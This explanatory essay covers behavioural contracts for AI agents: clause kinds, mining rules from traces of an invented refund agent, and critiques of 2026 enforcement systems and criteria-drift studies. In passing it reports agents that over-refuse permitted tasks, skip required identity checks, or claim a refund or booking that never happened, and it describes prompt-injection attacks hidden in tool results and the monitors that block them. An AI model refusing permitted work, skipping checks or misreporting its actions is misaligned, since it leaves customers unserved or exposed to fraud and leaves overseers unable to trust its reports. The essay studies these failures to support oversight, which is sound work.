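# Discovering the behavioural contracts of AI agents from what they do

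## What an agent contract is and two ways to arrive at one

A behavioural contract for an AI agent is a set of checkable statements, called clauses, about what the agent must, may and must not do. For example, a program can check "Look up the order before refunding it" against a record of what the agent did. "Treat customers fairly" can't be a clause until someone decides which recorded events would count as unfair. Most frameworks for agent contracts assume that a person writes the clauses before the agent goes to work. People or algorithms can also derive clauses from recordings of agents at work, by proposing rules that fit the recordings and then correcting the rules that turn out wrong.

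### Agents and their traces

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions such as a database search or a payment, and running it in a loop. The model proposes a call, ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model proposes another call or ends the task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model picks the steps as it goes, from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in code. One of its examples is customer support, where agents retrieve order histories and issue refunds.

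In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has six tools: it can look up an order, check a customer's identity, issue a refund, send a confirmation, edit a customer's contact details and hand a case to a member of staff. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity by sending a code to the phone number on file, refunds $38 and sends a confirmation.

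A trace is the recorded sequence of those actions and their results. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) represent each step by the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. Commercial logs hold more. OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation lists model responses and tool calls, with the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also include instructions, retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents, because a correct final answer does not show whether the steps behind it were justified. For example, the kettle's owner could get the right $38 even if the agent never checked who was asking.

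The agent's messages are a poor substitute for the results of its tool calls. In a later post on evaluating agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, giving the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The refund agent could likewise confirm a refund that was never paid.

### What a contract adds to a prompt

In a prompt, the sentence "always look up the order first" makes the model more likely to call the lookup tool, whereas in a contract it is a test that a separate program applies to the trace. The program returns the same verdict whatever led the model to act as it did. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, treats the prompt and the model as implementation details behind the contract, so engineers can replace either one and test the new version against the same clauses. Song complains that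 every part of a long prompt can affect every other, so a sentence added to fix one case routinely breaks another, but reports no controlled experiment on this.

Much of the vocabulary for clauses comes from Meyer (1992), who borrowed it from commerce in *Applying "Design by Contract"*. In his example, a client must give a Paris courier a package of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. The client's obligation is a precondition and the courier's is a postcondition. A tutorial from Eiffel Software adds the invariant, which in programming applies to a whole class of objects. For an agent, an invariant is a condition that holds at every step of a run. Agent contracts commonly need all three, along with ordering rules and permissions.

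| Kind of clause | What it states | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What must be true before an action | The order record shows a completed payment before the agent issues a refund. |
| Invariant | What must stay true throughout | Total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. |
| Postcondition | What must be true after an action | After a refund, the payment system shows a credit for that amount. |
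| Ordering rule | Which action must come before or after another | The agent looks up an order before refunding that order. |
| Permission | Which actions are open to the agent | The agent may read order records and issue refunds, but may not edit contact details without staff approval. |

These kinds overlap. An ordering rule, for instance, is a precondition about the past, such as that a lookup of this order has already happened. Distinguishing preconditions from postconditions still helps settle who is at fault. Meyer treats a failed precondition as a bug in the caller and a failed postcondition as a bug in the routine. An agent calls its tools, so it is at fault if it requests a refund on an unpaid order. If the refund tool reports success but no credit appears, the payment system is at fault. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) builds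 a similar division into the contract itself by pairing an assumption about the environment (the policy service supplies valid authorisation information) with a guarantee by the agent (refunds stay within the authorised limit).

Agents also need clauses that ordinary programs rarely need because, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes, their instructions are prompts and their execution involves chance. Song's contracts include conditions under which the agent must abstain, which means withholding a decision because evidence is missing and saying so. Evidence is missing when an order lookup times out, but a lookup that succeeds and finds no order may prove that the customer never bought anything, depending on how complete the database is. An agent that treats the timeout as proof will turn away genuine customers.

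A clause is built from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an event in the trace, such as "this step calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most $42". The full ordering rule in the table is that for every refund of order *o* at position *i*, there is a lookup of the same order *o* at some position *j* < *i*. The requirement that the orders match is easy to leave out. An agent that looks up order 114 and refunds order 141 satisfies a clause whose predicates compare only tool names.

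### Checking after the fact and blocking at run time

A checker can read a finished trace and report which clauses it violates. OpenAI's *Trace grading* documentation describes a commercial version, in which developers attach scores or labels to an agent's complete trace. Because the agent has already finished, the checker can't prevent the violations it reports, but its mistakes don't block the agent either.

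The same clause can be applied earlier. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, distinguish verification before, during and after execution. During execution, a monitor between the model and its tools adds each proposed call to the trace so far and evaluates the extended trace before the call runs. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the amount predicate is false and the monitor rejects the call. The monitor blocks violating calls by default, but a contract can instead have it substitute a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person. The model receives a short explanation so that it can correct the call and try again.

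Some clauses are hard to enforce by blocking actions. If a clause says every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation, no unfinished trace can violate it, because the confirmation may still come. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run has ended. Xiao and colleagues keep them pending and prompt the agent about them at the end of the session. Postconditions are hard to enforce for a different reason. The tool must run before anyone can test its effect, and hiding a bad result from the agent does not recover the refunded money.

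### Upfront specification and discovery

Upfront specification means writing the contract before observing the agent's behaviour. In Song's method, a business owner, supported by domain experts, approves what the agent should do, and an engineering lead helps write the evidence requirements. The first version records what the owner wants, regardless of what the agent does. The team then compares live runs with the contract and can revise it based on the findings.

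An automated method is not necessarily a discovery method. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn the rules stated in an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions into checks. The model is instructed to leave out anything inferred. *AgenTest* (2026) also extracts rules from instructions and tool definitions, then has a language model propose unstated rules from its general knowledge of the business. Both methods derive their clauses from text or background knowledge rather than from watching the agent.

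Discovery starts from traces. Its automatic form is specification mining, which researchers developed for ordinary programs before anyone applied it to agents. Whether a person or an algorithm does the proposing, the work goes round a loop:

1. **Record runs.** One run is a weak guide. As *AgentTrails* (2026) points out, the same task can produce different tool orders, repeated calls or different branches from one run to the next.
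2. **Propose a clause.** A reviewer notices a regularity, or an algorithm fills in a template such as "every *X* has an earlier *Y*" with each pair of tools in turn.
3. **Test the clause on other runs.** These are held-out data, cases kept aside while the clause was being formed. Where a run breaks the clause, somebody has to judge whether the clause is wrong or the run is.
4. **Enforce it.** A cautious team has the checker write warnings to a log for a while before allowing it to block anything.
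5. **Revise or withdraw it.** If the clause flags acceptable behaviour (a false alarm), the team loosens it. If unacceptable behaviour gets through (a missed violation), the team tightens it or adds another. Changing a clause in the light of such cases is refinement, and some clauses deserve deletion instead.

A short online note, *Spec mining is codification's operational mechanism*, describes nearly the same cycle and warns that it can turn accidents and biases into rules. To counter this, it proposes letting later cases overturn any mined rule.

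Enforcement can hide those later cases. In Xiao and colleagues' system, the monitor removes rejected calls from the trace it continues to check. A team that mined only such traces would never see the legitimate refunds that a bad clause had blocked, and the clause would look better supported each week it was in force. The team needs to keep a separate log of blocked calls and have someone read it.

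### Twenty refunds

The following 20 traces are an invention for illustration. Each comes from the shop's refund agent and contains one refund.

| Invented runs | Sequence of calls | Refund amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | look up order, check identity, refund, confirm | $9 to $184 |
| 16–17 | check identity, look up order, refund, confirm | $31 and $76 |
| 18–20 | look up order, refund, confirm | $12 to $58 |

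The shop's owner wants an order lookup and an identity check before every refund, in either order. There is no $200 limit. The shop sells coffee machines at $450, but none were returned on the days of these runs. The miner is naive and is not given any of this information. It treats all 20 runs as positive examples, which are records of what happened with nothing marked as forbidden, and keeps any pattern that has no exceptions.

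The miner finds that all 20 refunds follow a lookup of the same order, so it keeps the clause. The rule is real, because without the order record the agent cannot know that the purchase took place or what it cost. But the mined version may be too loose. All 20 lookups returned an order, so the traces fit "call the lookup tool" as well as they fit "obtain the order record". If the database times out, a clause that requires only the call will allow the refund even though the agent has no order record.

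"Every refund is under $200" also holds in all 20 runs, so the miner keeps it too, though a limit of $185 would have fit equally well. The traces support this coincidence as strongly as they support the lookup rule. If one legitimate refund in twenty is for $200 or more, and runs are independent, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 runs will include none that large. Once the clause is used to block calls, it will wrongly block the first legitimate refund of $200 or more. Reading the clause wouldn't reveal the error, because a shop could sensibly cap its refunds.

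The agent checks identity before 17 of the 20 refunds but skips the check in runs 18 to 20. Those three exceptions are enough for the miner to discard the pattern, and the resulting contract lets anyone with an order number collect a refund. If the miner also lists every sequence it has seen as permitted, the list will include "look up order, refund, confirm", which is a common shortcut but a wrong one.

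Letting the miner tolerate some exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to keep the identity check, which protects customers from fraud, also keeps a harmless habit that is more regular. Suppose the miner keeps any pattern that holds at least 80% of the time. It then keeps the identity check, which holds 85% of the time, and the checker correctly flags runs 18 to 20. But 15 of the 17 runs that contain an identity check (88%) look up the order first. The miner therefore also keeps "look up the order before checking identity", which doesn't matter to the shop, and the checker wrongly flags runs 16 and 17.

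Traces are a good way to measure how often an agent does something. What it ought to do depends on the shop's purposes, its customers' interests and the law, and traces give at best indirect evidence about these. They help least with actions that never occur. In the 20 runs, the agent never edits a customer's contact details or hands a case to staff. The owner forbids it to edit contact details on its own but very much wants it to call for help when a case is doubtful. A miner that prohibits any action absent from the traces would prohibit both. Telling such cases apart requires information from outside the traces, such as a written policy, a label marking runs 18 to 20 as mistakes, or the owner's answer when asked about a $450 refund.

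## Tests of contracts written in advance

The owner of the refund shop already knows that every refund needs an identity check, so the owner can write that clause down instead of inferring it from 20 traces. Several systems published in 2026 test whether software can make an agent follow such a clause.

### From single routines to whole sessions

Meyer wrote contracts for individual routines in a program, and specification languages such as JML for Java and Spec# for C# later let tools check such contracts. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole session. Over a session of many turns, an agent will sometimes lapse in small ways, such as giving a curt reply, and a contract that ended the session at every such lapse would be useless. The paper therefore separates clauses that must never fail from clauses that may fail briefly, and adds instructions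 for repairing those brief failures.

The contract is a tuple, *C* = (*P*, *I*, *G*, *R*). For the refund agent, the four parts could look like this:

- ***P*, preconditions:** tests on the state before the session begins, such as "the customer has opened a support case".
- ***I*, invariants:** tests on every state during the session, such as "no card number appears in the conversation".
- ***G*, governance policies:** tests on every action, such as "no refund exceeds $42 without approval".
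- ***R*, recovery:** a mapping from a failed clause and the current state to a short sequence of corrective actions, such as asking the model to rewrite a rude reply.

Invariants and governance policies can each be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard clause breaches the contract. An agent may violate a soft clause as long as it complies again within a set number of steps. Recovery applies only to soft clauses. If *R* has no remedy for a failure, the monitor passes it to a person or to the software coordinating the agents.

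Because the model's behaviour involves chance, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. At each step, the hard score is the share of hard clauses that hold and the soft score is the share of soft clauses that hold. An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies the contract over a session if, provided the preconditions hold at the start, both of these statements are true:

- With probability at least *p*, the hard score is 1 at every step.
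- With probability at least *p*, whenever the soft score drops below 1 − *δ*, it returns to 1 − *δ* or higher within *k* steps.

If *p* = 0.99, *δ* = 0.1, *k* = 3 and the contract has ten soft clauses, at least 99% of sessions must contain no hard violations. In at least 99% of sessions, whenever two or more soft clauses fail at a step, there must be a step within the next three at which at most one fails.

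Bhardwaj uses a short calculation to argue for recovery. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a lapse only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If recovery repairs 95% of lapses, the chance that no lapse goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. Part of the improvement comes from changing the standard from no lapses to no unrepaired lapses. That standard is reasonable for tone, which the agent can correct in its next reply, but not for a refund to a fraudster, which a second attempt can't undo.

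### The drift bound

An agent's behaviour may also move away from the contract gradually over a long session, which Bhardwaj calls drift. The theory measures drift, *D*, by comparing how often the agent takes each kind of action with how often it did so in reference sessions. *D* is 0 when the frequencies match and 1 when the two sets of sessions have no kinds of action in common. Someone must first judge that the reference sessions comply with the contract, so even this contract, written in advance, takes one of its standards from observed behaviour.

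The model of drift is a standard equation for a quantity that noise disturbs and some force pulls back:

d*D* = (*α* − *γD*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

Here *α* is the rate at which drift builds up without enforcement, *γ* is the strength with which enforcement pulls it back, and *σ* sets the size of the random fluctuations, *W*. Average drift settles at *D*\* = *α*/*γ*, which is 0.1 for invented values of *α* = 0.02 per turn and *γ* = 0.2. Doubling *γ* would halve it. If *σ* is 0.02, then by the theorem the chance that drift exceeds 0.2 at any given moment is at most 0.7%.

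The result depends on constant *α* and *γ*, a pull proportional to the drift, normally distributed noise and a session long enough to approach equilibrium. *D*\* is an average, so individual sessions can exceed it. Bhardwaj's condition that *γ* be greater than *α* guarantees only that this average is below 1, and the measure cannot go above 1 anyway. Setting a useful limit requires estimating both rates for the agent in question.

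The drift experiment weakly supports the drift model. It used 12-turn sessions and a score that also counts violated clauses. For GPT-5.2, the score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. Under the drift model, a score that starts below its equilibrium should rise fastest at the beginning and then level off. The highest score among the four language models was 0.264, but the sessions ended while drift was still rising. Bhardwaj did not compute drift scores for agents without a contract, so there is no evidence that the contract reduced drift.

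### What the 1,980 sessions measured

One of the two parts of Bhardwaj's evaluation is a benchmark of 200 scenarios, which are synthetic traces of five to eight steps that involve no live model. The checker found every violation marked in them. But a trace about leaked personal data already contains a field recording that a leak occurred, so the checker only has to read the field. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this tests the checker's consistency and does not show whether anything can detect the leak.

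The 1,980 sessions used live models, all on the same ten financial-advice tasks. The main comparison used seven models in 420 sessions, and the other experiments used four of those models. In the contracted sessions, the prompt included the contract's rules, a monitor checked each turn, and a soft violation triggered one request for a corrected answer. The uncontracted sessions had none of these. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply satisfied the contract's 12 testable clauses. Bhardwaj describes a plan to compare this judge with a human expert and report their agreement in the discussion, but the discussion gives no agreement figure.

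The main finding is that contracted agents had between 5.2 and 6.8 detected soft violations per session, against 0 to 0.3 for uncontracted agents. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, meaning that the contract exposes violations that would otherwise go undetected. An uncontracted agent in everyday use has no detector, so it would have no violations recorded however badly it behaved, but for this comparison Bhardwaj replayed the uncontracted sessions through the same evaluator afterwards. The transparency explanation therefore fails whether or not the evaluator properly applied the same soft clauses to those sessions. If it did, there were almost no hidden violations to expose, and the agents that had the rules in their prompts broke them about 60 times as often. If it did not, the near-zero baseline is an artefact. For GPT-5.2, the difference between the groups is almost 34 standard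 deviations, which looks more like a difference in how violations were measured than in how the agents behaved.

Hard-clause compliance ranged from 88% to 100% with the contract and from 84% to 100% without it. Only Mistral Large 3 (83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (91.4% to 94.6%) improved significantly. The experiment logged hard violations but did not try to correct them, so the improvement may come only from putting the rules in the prompt. These percentages are averages over clauses and turns. Claude Opus 4.6 still averaged 1.93 hard violations per six-turn session with the contract, although one is enough to breach it. The results do not include the share of sessions with no hard violation, which is what *p* describes.

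Of the four models in the 12-turn experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly recovered from every soft violation, Llama 3.3 70B from half and Mistral Large 3 from 17%. By default, Bhardwaj's software only sends a notification, and a developer has to supply the corrective action. The experiments did ask the model to try again, but a separate comparison with recovery switched off casts doubt on whether this had any effect.

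| Model | Soft violations per session, recovery on | Soft violations per session, recovery off | Reliability index, recovery on | Reliability index, recovery off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.07 | 6.07 | 0.949 | 0.741 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0.927 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.97 | 3.97 | 0.967 | 0.768 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.83 | 6.83 | 0.908 | 0.693 |

The violation counts are identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for independent sessions with models that vary from run to run. Bhardwaj gives two incompatible accounts of the scoring. In one, the software scores the reply before recovery, so the counts could not reflect any improvement. In the other, it scores the corrected reply, in which case the identical counts mean that recovery made no difference. The drop in the reliability index is not independent evidence that recovery works, because the index's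 formula includes recovery. Showing that recovery changes behaviour would require comparing how often agents return to compliance with and without the request to try again.

Because the contract was in the prompt, words such as "prohibited" also helped trigger the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, which hosted the models. The filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate financial-advice sessions until Bhardwaj chose a looser setting and softened the contract's wording.

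### Contracts that block the call

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, provides better evidence about enforcement because its monitor can stop a call before the tool runs. Its clauses use linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for describing sequences with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software converts each clause into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive.

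For "no refund until approval", the automaton starts in a waiting state. An approval moves it to an approved state, where refunds are allowed. A refund request that arrives while it is waiting moves it to a failed state, and the monitor rejects the call. Ordinary code compares the amount with the $42 cap and passes the automaton a yes or no, so the automaton does not have to store amounts. The contract's assumption and guarantee have separate automata, so the monitor can report which one failed.

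A language model drafts the formulas from policy documents, using a fixed vocabulary of predicates. Software translates them back into plain language, and people inspect them before use. ContrAgent also checks whether all the clauses can be satisfied at once. This catches contradictions, but a consistent contract can still leave out the identity check.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks.

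| Benchmark | Source of the clauses | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SOPBench: live customer-service tasks | The benchmark's operating procedures | The agent correctly avoids forbidden tasks 98% of the time, up from 32%, and completes 90% of permitted tasks, down from 91%. |
| AgentDojo: replayed attacks hidden in tool results | The benchmark's task and environment specifications | Successful attacks fall from 18.0% to 5.3%. |
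| R-Judge: 571 recorded agent sessions, some unsafe | The benchmark's list of risk types | The checker catches 87% of unsafe sessions, and 97% of its alarms are correct. |
| τ²-bench: recorded customer-service sessions | The benchmark's written policies | Claude 3.7 completes no task reliably over four attempts without breaking a clause. |

SOPBench is the only live test of the four. Putting the procedures in the agent's prompt instead of using ContrAgent achieved 94% safety but reduced completed tasks to 64%, because the agent refused too much. Having a second language model check every call achieved 98% safety but let only 24% of permitted tasks through. With a weaker model as the agent, safety under prompting fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's completed tasks fell to 68%, because blocking bad calls doesn't make a weak agent finish its tasks.

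These are strong results for enforcing known rules, but the benchmark's procedures supplied both the clauses and the definition of a forbidden task, so nobody had to work out which rules mattered. Even so, when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe traces, the library caught only 75.1% of them. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to traces where no clause in the library applied. For the model used in the live test, replay caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe traces, which is hard to reconcile with 98% safety in live use.

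The AgentDojo test includes a small attempt at discovery. When Xiao and colleagues added clauses mined from recorded attacks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell further, to 1.7%. They acknowledge that they mined and tested on the same attacks, so the figure shows only how well the clauses describe known attacks. The 5.3% result does not depend on clauses mined from the attacks, but it uses the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which recipients are legitimate, and a deployed agent would not have those solutions.

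On τ²-bench, the main result depends on a single clause. All three of the benchmark's policies forbid the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the sessions that ended with the right outcome. Without that clause, the share of tasks it completed reliably and compliantly rises from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain. The checker was right in both cases, and it is up to whoever wrote the policy to decide whether the rule deserves so much weight.

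### Taking clauses only from written instructions

AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience*, falls between the two routes to a contract. It writes the contract automatically and uses a language model to grade traces, but it takes its policy rules only from what the agent's instructions and tool descriptions state. If it finds no explicit rule of a given type, it returns an empty list.

In one airline example, a customer with seven reservations asks the agent to cancel those that conflict. The agent cancels the right two, and τ²-bench awards full marks. AgentPex, which had extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its actions, gives the run 85 out of 100. It flags four messages that combined text with a tool call and four minor style lapses, including a remark that the new itinerary "makes more sense". According to Xiao and colleagues, AgentPex found a procedural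 violation in 83% of the Claude traces that earned full marks for their outcome.

AgentPex also marks the agent down for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them. The airline's policy does not require this check, though it is sensible because a cancellation can fail silently. The expectation comes from a plan that the language model generates for each task, so some of AgentPex's grading goes beyond explicit rules.

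For the refund shop, explicit extraction would be only as good as the instructions. If they mention the order lookup but omit the identity check, AgentPex will report every missing lookup and have no policy rule against the three refunds paid to unidentified customers.

### Revising a contract from production runs

Song's method covers how people obtain a contract's clauses. The contract has five parts: the context and preconditions, the requests it covers, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and operating limits, including absolute prohibitions. Unlike Bhardwaj's tuple, it includes justified abstention among the acceptable outcomes.

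Each contract covers one consequential decision and has one accountable owner. The owner works with domain experts on a library of roughly 8 to 20 situations, including missing records and hostile requests. Engineers then check whether the rules are workable with the real data. If an order database can't distinguish a missing order from a failed lookup, for example, they return the problem to the owner, who may choose another source, narrow the contract or tell the agent to abstain. Experts also label sample cases independently, and Song treats persistent disagreement between them as a sign that a rule is ambiguous.

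After release, the team compares every production run with the situations and the rules. If a bad run is covered by both a situation and a rule, this suggests a fault in the agent or its data. If a rule covers the run but no situation does, the library needs a new entry. If no rule covers the run, or the rule is ambiguous, the contract itself is defective. The team also looks for clusters of runs unlike any situation in the library, which may reveal work that nobody anticipated. This is discovery from traces, but only the owner can turn a finding into a clause. Song also forbids any automatic optimiser from changing the criteria used to score it, which prevents what an agent already does from becoming the standard for what it should do.

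Song requires an agent to pass repeated trials before release, and a test case passes only if the agent succeeds every time. An agent that handles a case correctly 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of passing five independent trials in a row, so the requirement is strict about common failures. But five trials will usually miss a breach that happens once in a thousand runs.

The evidence for the method is thin. The only executed case study involves no language model. In it, an ordinary function treats a missing facility record as zero capacity and reports a false shortage of 200 kW, while a version written to the contract reports insufficient evidence. The other case study uses numbers that Song says are made up to illustrate the process. Nobody has yet measured whether owners who follow the method end up with better clauses.

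ContrAgent shows that software can enforce a clear clause about tool calls while adding only about 0.14 seconds to a typical SOPBench task. But every compliance score depends on the contract used to measure it. Bhardwaj warns that a contract that checks only the length of replies would produce excellent scores and a false sense of security. None of these evaluations includes the kind of study needed to test the choice of clauses. In such a study, several teams would write contracts for the same agent, and independent reviewers would judge later cases without seeing any of the contracts. The researchers would then use those judgments to count each contract's false alarms and missed violations.

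### The case for writing first

The strongest reason to write some clauses in advance is that certain actions must not happen even once. A method that learns from incidents, such as the AutoSpec system covered later, needs an incident to happen first. The owner of the shop can forbid the agent to edit contact details without first seeing it redirect a customer's account to a stranger's email address. Song takes hostile situations from published catalogues of known attacks, so a team writing its first contract can use other organisations' experience before it has any traces of its own.

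Legal duties do not depend on what agents usually do. Bhardwaj's financial contract includes mandatory risk warnings and a ban on unauthorised trades, modelled on the requirements of the SEC and FINRA, which oversee US securities markets and brokers. If an agent omitted the warning from a thousand conversations, a miner would infer that the warning is optional, but the firm would still have to explain every omission to its regulator.

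Written clauses also make it easier to hold someone responsible. Each of Song's contracts names its owner, and each rule has a permanent identifier. When a refund goes wrong, the shop can find out which version of the rule applied and who approved it. A mined clause comes with a count of the runs that fit it, but a person would still have to decide that the pattern should bind the agent.

This case is most convincing when the owner knows what to forbid and a program can recognise it in a tool call, as with "Do not edit contact details without staff approval". A rule such as "Hand doubtful cases to staff" meets neither condition until somebody decides what counts as doubtful, and the owner may not know that before seeing some cases.

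## Studies of why it is hard to decide what a contract should say

Difficulty in defining a doubtful case may be common. *Ingest*, a web note from March 2026 about Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, claims that "the hard part is often figuring out what the contract should say", and that enforcing a known contract is easier. The note presents this as opinion and offers no data.

Xiao and colleagues' enforcement tests don't show how hard it is to decide what a contract should say, because their rules came from a benchmark. Better evidence comes from studies of people setting standards for a model's output, tests that apply written rules to many responses, and the economics of contracts between people. Most of this evidence concerns text or spreadsheets rather than tool calls, and none of it measures on a common scale how hard it is to choose rules and how hard it is to enforce them.

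### People change their criteria as they grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched developers decide what counts as good output from a language model. The developers used EvalGen, a tool that turns their standards into automatic checks. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, such as a limit on length, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as Python code or as instructions for a language model that grades the outputs. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those marks, weighing the share of bad outputs it catches against the share of good outputs it wrongly flags.

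Shankar and colleagues recruited through Twitter and took the first nine volunteers who had experience building products with language models. All nine started with the same task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with a sentence about them. Its prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for this output while thinking aloud. Two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and the other seven began with criteria.

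Eight of the nine participants said GPT-4's suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted. But as they graded outputs, five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output in which even one extracted name was not a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they required only that most of the names be proper nouns.

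Two participants understood the ban on hashtags differently. One did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character, so it matched one person's grades and not the other's. More grading could not fix this, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave a median score of 4 out of 7.

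People need criteria to grade outputs, but their criteria change as they grade. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Someone who writes a contract before seeing any traces has had no chance to revise their criteria in this way.

Some drift is useful because a new criterion can record a failure that nobody had imagined. For example, the shop's owner might read a trace in which the order lookup times out and add a clause about it. Moving from "all" to "most" is harder to judge, because the strict version may have been unreasonable or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. The owner could likewise read a hundred traces in which the agent skips the identity check on small refunds, notice no complaints, and conclude that small refunds don't need one. If some of those refunds went to fraudsters whom nobody has caught yet, that conclusion is wrong.

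The study's design may exaggerate drift. The researchers chose the task for most participants, who had only just encountered it, whereas a shop owner may have dealt with refunds for years. Participants also gave each output a single mark covering all the criteria, and some struggled to keep the whole list in mind. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

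Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that participants had little time for repeated revision. They still doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to particular outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. Their prediction is reasonable, but 40-minute sessions can't test it. A longer study could, by following a team through several months and a change of model.

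### Learning or anchoring

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found drift again in a study that separated criteria written before seeing any output from criteria written afterwards. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's help. For each of three prompts, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to that prompt, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes refining their criteria or adding new ones.

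The experts could say a lot before seeing any answers. Dietitians set minimum amounts of protein, limits on added sugar and acceptable calorie deficits, and teachers named the solution methods that a hint should mention. But they mostly left out presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria beforehand about whether an answer was easy to understand or how it was laid out. After reading some answers, they added an average of 4.2 criteria each on ease of understanding and 1.4 on visual layout.

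The answers also revealed missing criteria. One dietitian added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Their criteria also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so they seem to have known the principle but not listed every diet it covered.

Other additions described what the participants had just read. After reading an answer that opened by telling the user a product was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should state right away whether a product is ideal. Criteria became more alike across the groups once everyone had seen the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues therefore question how much of the drift is genuine. Participants may have discovered standards they would endorse on reflection, or they may have anchored on the examples they had seen. The second possibility resembles overfitting, in which a statistical model matches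 its training cases so closely that it does badly on new ones.

The experiment by Szymanski and colleagues can't separate anchoring from real learning. All participants in a field saw the same answers, and the instructions encouraged changes by inviting them to refine or add criteria. No group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without answers to read, so we can't tell how many additions came from having more time. A better test would give different answers to different groups. Anchoring would make each group's criteria resemble the answers it saw, whereas real learning should bring the groups closer to a common list. The researchers also didn't test whether the earlier or the later criteria led to more reliable grading.

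Five language models did the same exercise, and their criteria followed the answers more closely than people's did. People added criteria about errors and omissions, while the models mostly turned what an answer already contained into a requirement. These were models from 2024 with deliberately simple prompts, so newer ones may do better. Still, a model that reads traces and proposes contract clauses may only describe what the agent usually does, including what it does badly.

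The two research teams draw opposite lessons from how teachers mark work. Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors revise their marking schemes as they find common errors. Szymanski and colleagues cite the advice to write the scheme before reading any student's work. As a compromise, they propose that experts write criteria first and then, if the budget allows, examine outputs slowly for errors and omissions.

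Writing a contract before reading the agent's traces leaves a record of later changes. Suppose the owner writes "check identity before every refund" and, after a week of reading traces, wants to exempt refunds under $20. With the first version on file, the team can see that someone has loosened the rule and ask for a reason other than the agent's habit of breaking it.

### Comparing many attempts at one task

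Software can compare more outputs than most people will read. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to find faults in rubrics, which are lists of plain-language criteria that a language model applies when grading work. A rubric resembles a contract, with criteria in place of clauses, but it produces a score and doesn't block anything.

In their invented example, a user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires a column labelled Total, correct sums and no changes to the other sheets. Three attempts at the task reveal two problems with the rubric.

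| What the agent did | Result under the rubric |
|---|---|
| Wrote a formula for each total | Passes every criterion |
| Calculated the same totals and pasted them in as fixed numbers | Passes every criterion |
| Wrote the formulas, but also restyled a heading on another sheet | Depends on whether the judge counts restyling as modification |

The rubric gives the pasted totals the same score as the formulas, even though the totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a sales figure, so it needs another criterion. It also needs to define "modification", as the restyled heading shows. A careful reader might have spotted either problem from the rubric alone, but the attempts make both much easier to see.

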